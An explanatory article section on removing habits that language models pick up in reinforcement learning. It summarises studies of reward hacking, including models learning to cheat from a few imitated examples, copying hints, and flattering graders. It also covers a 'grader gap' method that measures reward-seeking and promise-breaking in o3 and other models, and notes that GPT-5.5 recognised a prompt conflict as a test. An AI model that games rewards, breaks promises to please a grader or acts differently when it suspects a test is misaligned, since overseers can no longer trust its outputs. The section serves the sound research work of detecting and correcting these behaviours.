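*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows that a small number of examples from another model can introduce a habit. Its models first imitated 2,000 solutions from another model, then trained with a reward that they could earn by cheating. Cheating emerged in most models even when only 5% of the solutions, or about 100, contained it. Without the imitation step, most off-the-shelf models had little tendency to cheat. The reward favoured cheating once the examples had introduced it, so the result applies most directly to habits that increase reward.

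### Pairs that differ only in the habit

The cleanest comparison is between two rollouts that are identical except for the habit. For the announcement, it is enough to delete it and score the rollout again. A single pair can show what GRPO would need thousands of rollouts to establish.

Editing is harder for a habit that comes early, such as restating the problem, because the rest of the text depends on it. The model must write a new continuation after the edit, and the score again depends partly on luck, so developers need many continuations. The edited text may also be something the model would almost never write, and training on such text can have side effects.

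*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a related test for diagnosis rather than training. The researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole, such as a hint that gave away the answer. They then replaced the hint with a wrong one or scored the response with a checker that lacked the loophole. They counted an answer as cheating if it earned the reward only while the loophole existed. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the hint was missing or wrong. Like an edited pair, this test requires the investigator to know what to change, but it changes the task instead of the rollout.

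### A penalty on the habit

Subtracting a penalty lowers the reward of rollouts with the habit, but it doesn't create rollouts without it. If all 16 rollouts in a group have the habit, each loses the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels the penalty. If one lacks it and the penalty is 0.2, that rollout's advantage rises by about 0.19. When the habit is nearly universal, a penalty therefore has to be combined with one of the other methods, which can produce rollouts without the habit.

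Penalizing the habit's probability avoids this problem. If the model gives the habit probability p, adding −log(1 − p) to the training loss pushes the habit's log-odds down by an amount proportional to p. The push is strongest when the habit is nearly certain, and it works even if every rollout contains the habit. However, developers need to know which tokens begin the habit, and the model may learn to express the same thing in other words.

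Narrow corrections can work. *The Last Fingerprint* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted how often ChatGPT uses em dashes after users objected. A penalty can also have effects beyond its target. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one network to exploit a reward and another to detect the exploits. Training against a bias towards long answers also lowered the rate of flattery from 72.4% to 42.1%. This side effect was welcome, but it presumably arises from shared parameters, so a penalty on a harmless habit could also weaken a skill.

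### Opposed beliefs about the grader

No edit to a rollout can isolate a habit that concerns motives, such as reward-seeking, in the way that moving the coin in CoinRun can show whether an agent is pursuing it. To study o3, OpenAI and Apollo Research therefore taught two copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about the grader and compared them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why instilling one belief would not be enough to measure reward-seeking. Suppose a model reads synthetic documents in which the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, to loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be seeking the grader's approval, but it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may have made them more salient. This is why the documents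 also give another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, the opposite preference, and why the second copy of the model learns the reverse of both.

The measure is the grader gap:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the other authority prefers loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and the other authority prefers them).

If the documents only make comprehensions more salient, both rates rise and the difference stays near zero. If the model follows the other authority, the difference is negative. The formula gives a difference of 78 percentage points for the late version of OpenAI's o3 on the promise-breaking test, and 16 for the early version.

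In the late version, the rate of promise-breaking stayed near its original level in the copy that learned the grader rewards completing the task, but fell sharply in the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. This suggests that the late version was already behaving as if the grader rewarded completion. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's removes that effect if it is equally strong in both.

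The researchers used documents because a model may not treat an implausible statement in its prompt as true, or may identify it as a test. When a prompt contained a conflict between a grader and a user, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards, and its average gap was 86 points, against 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a similarly trained copy of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this copy had absorbed the training less deeply. Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the authority it had learned to flatter.

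These are good checks, but developers still have to suspect a motive before they can test for it, and the method detects the motive without removing it. Further training against promise-breaking might teach the model that the grader now rewards honesty, without making it care less about the grader. The gap also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal, because both follow the grader as long as it has power over them.
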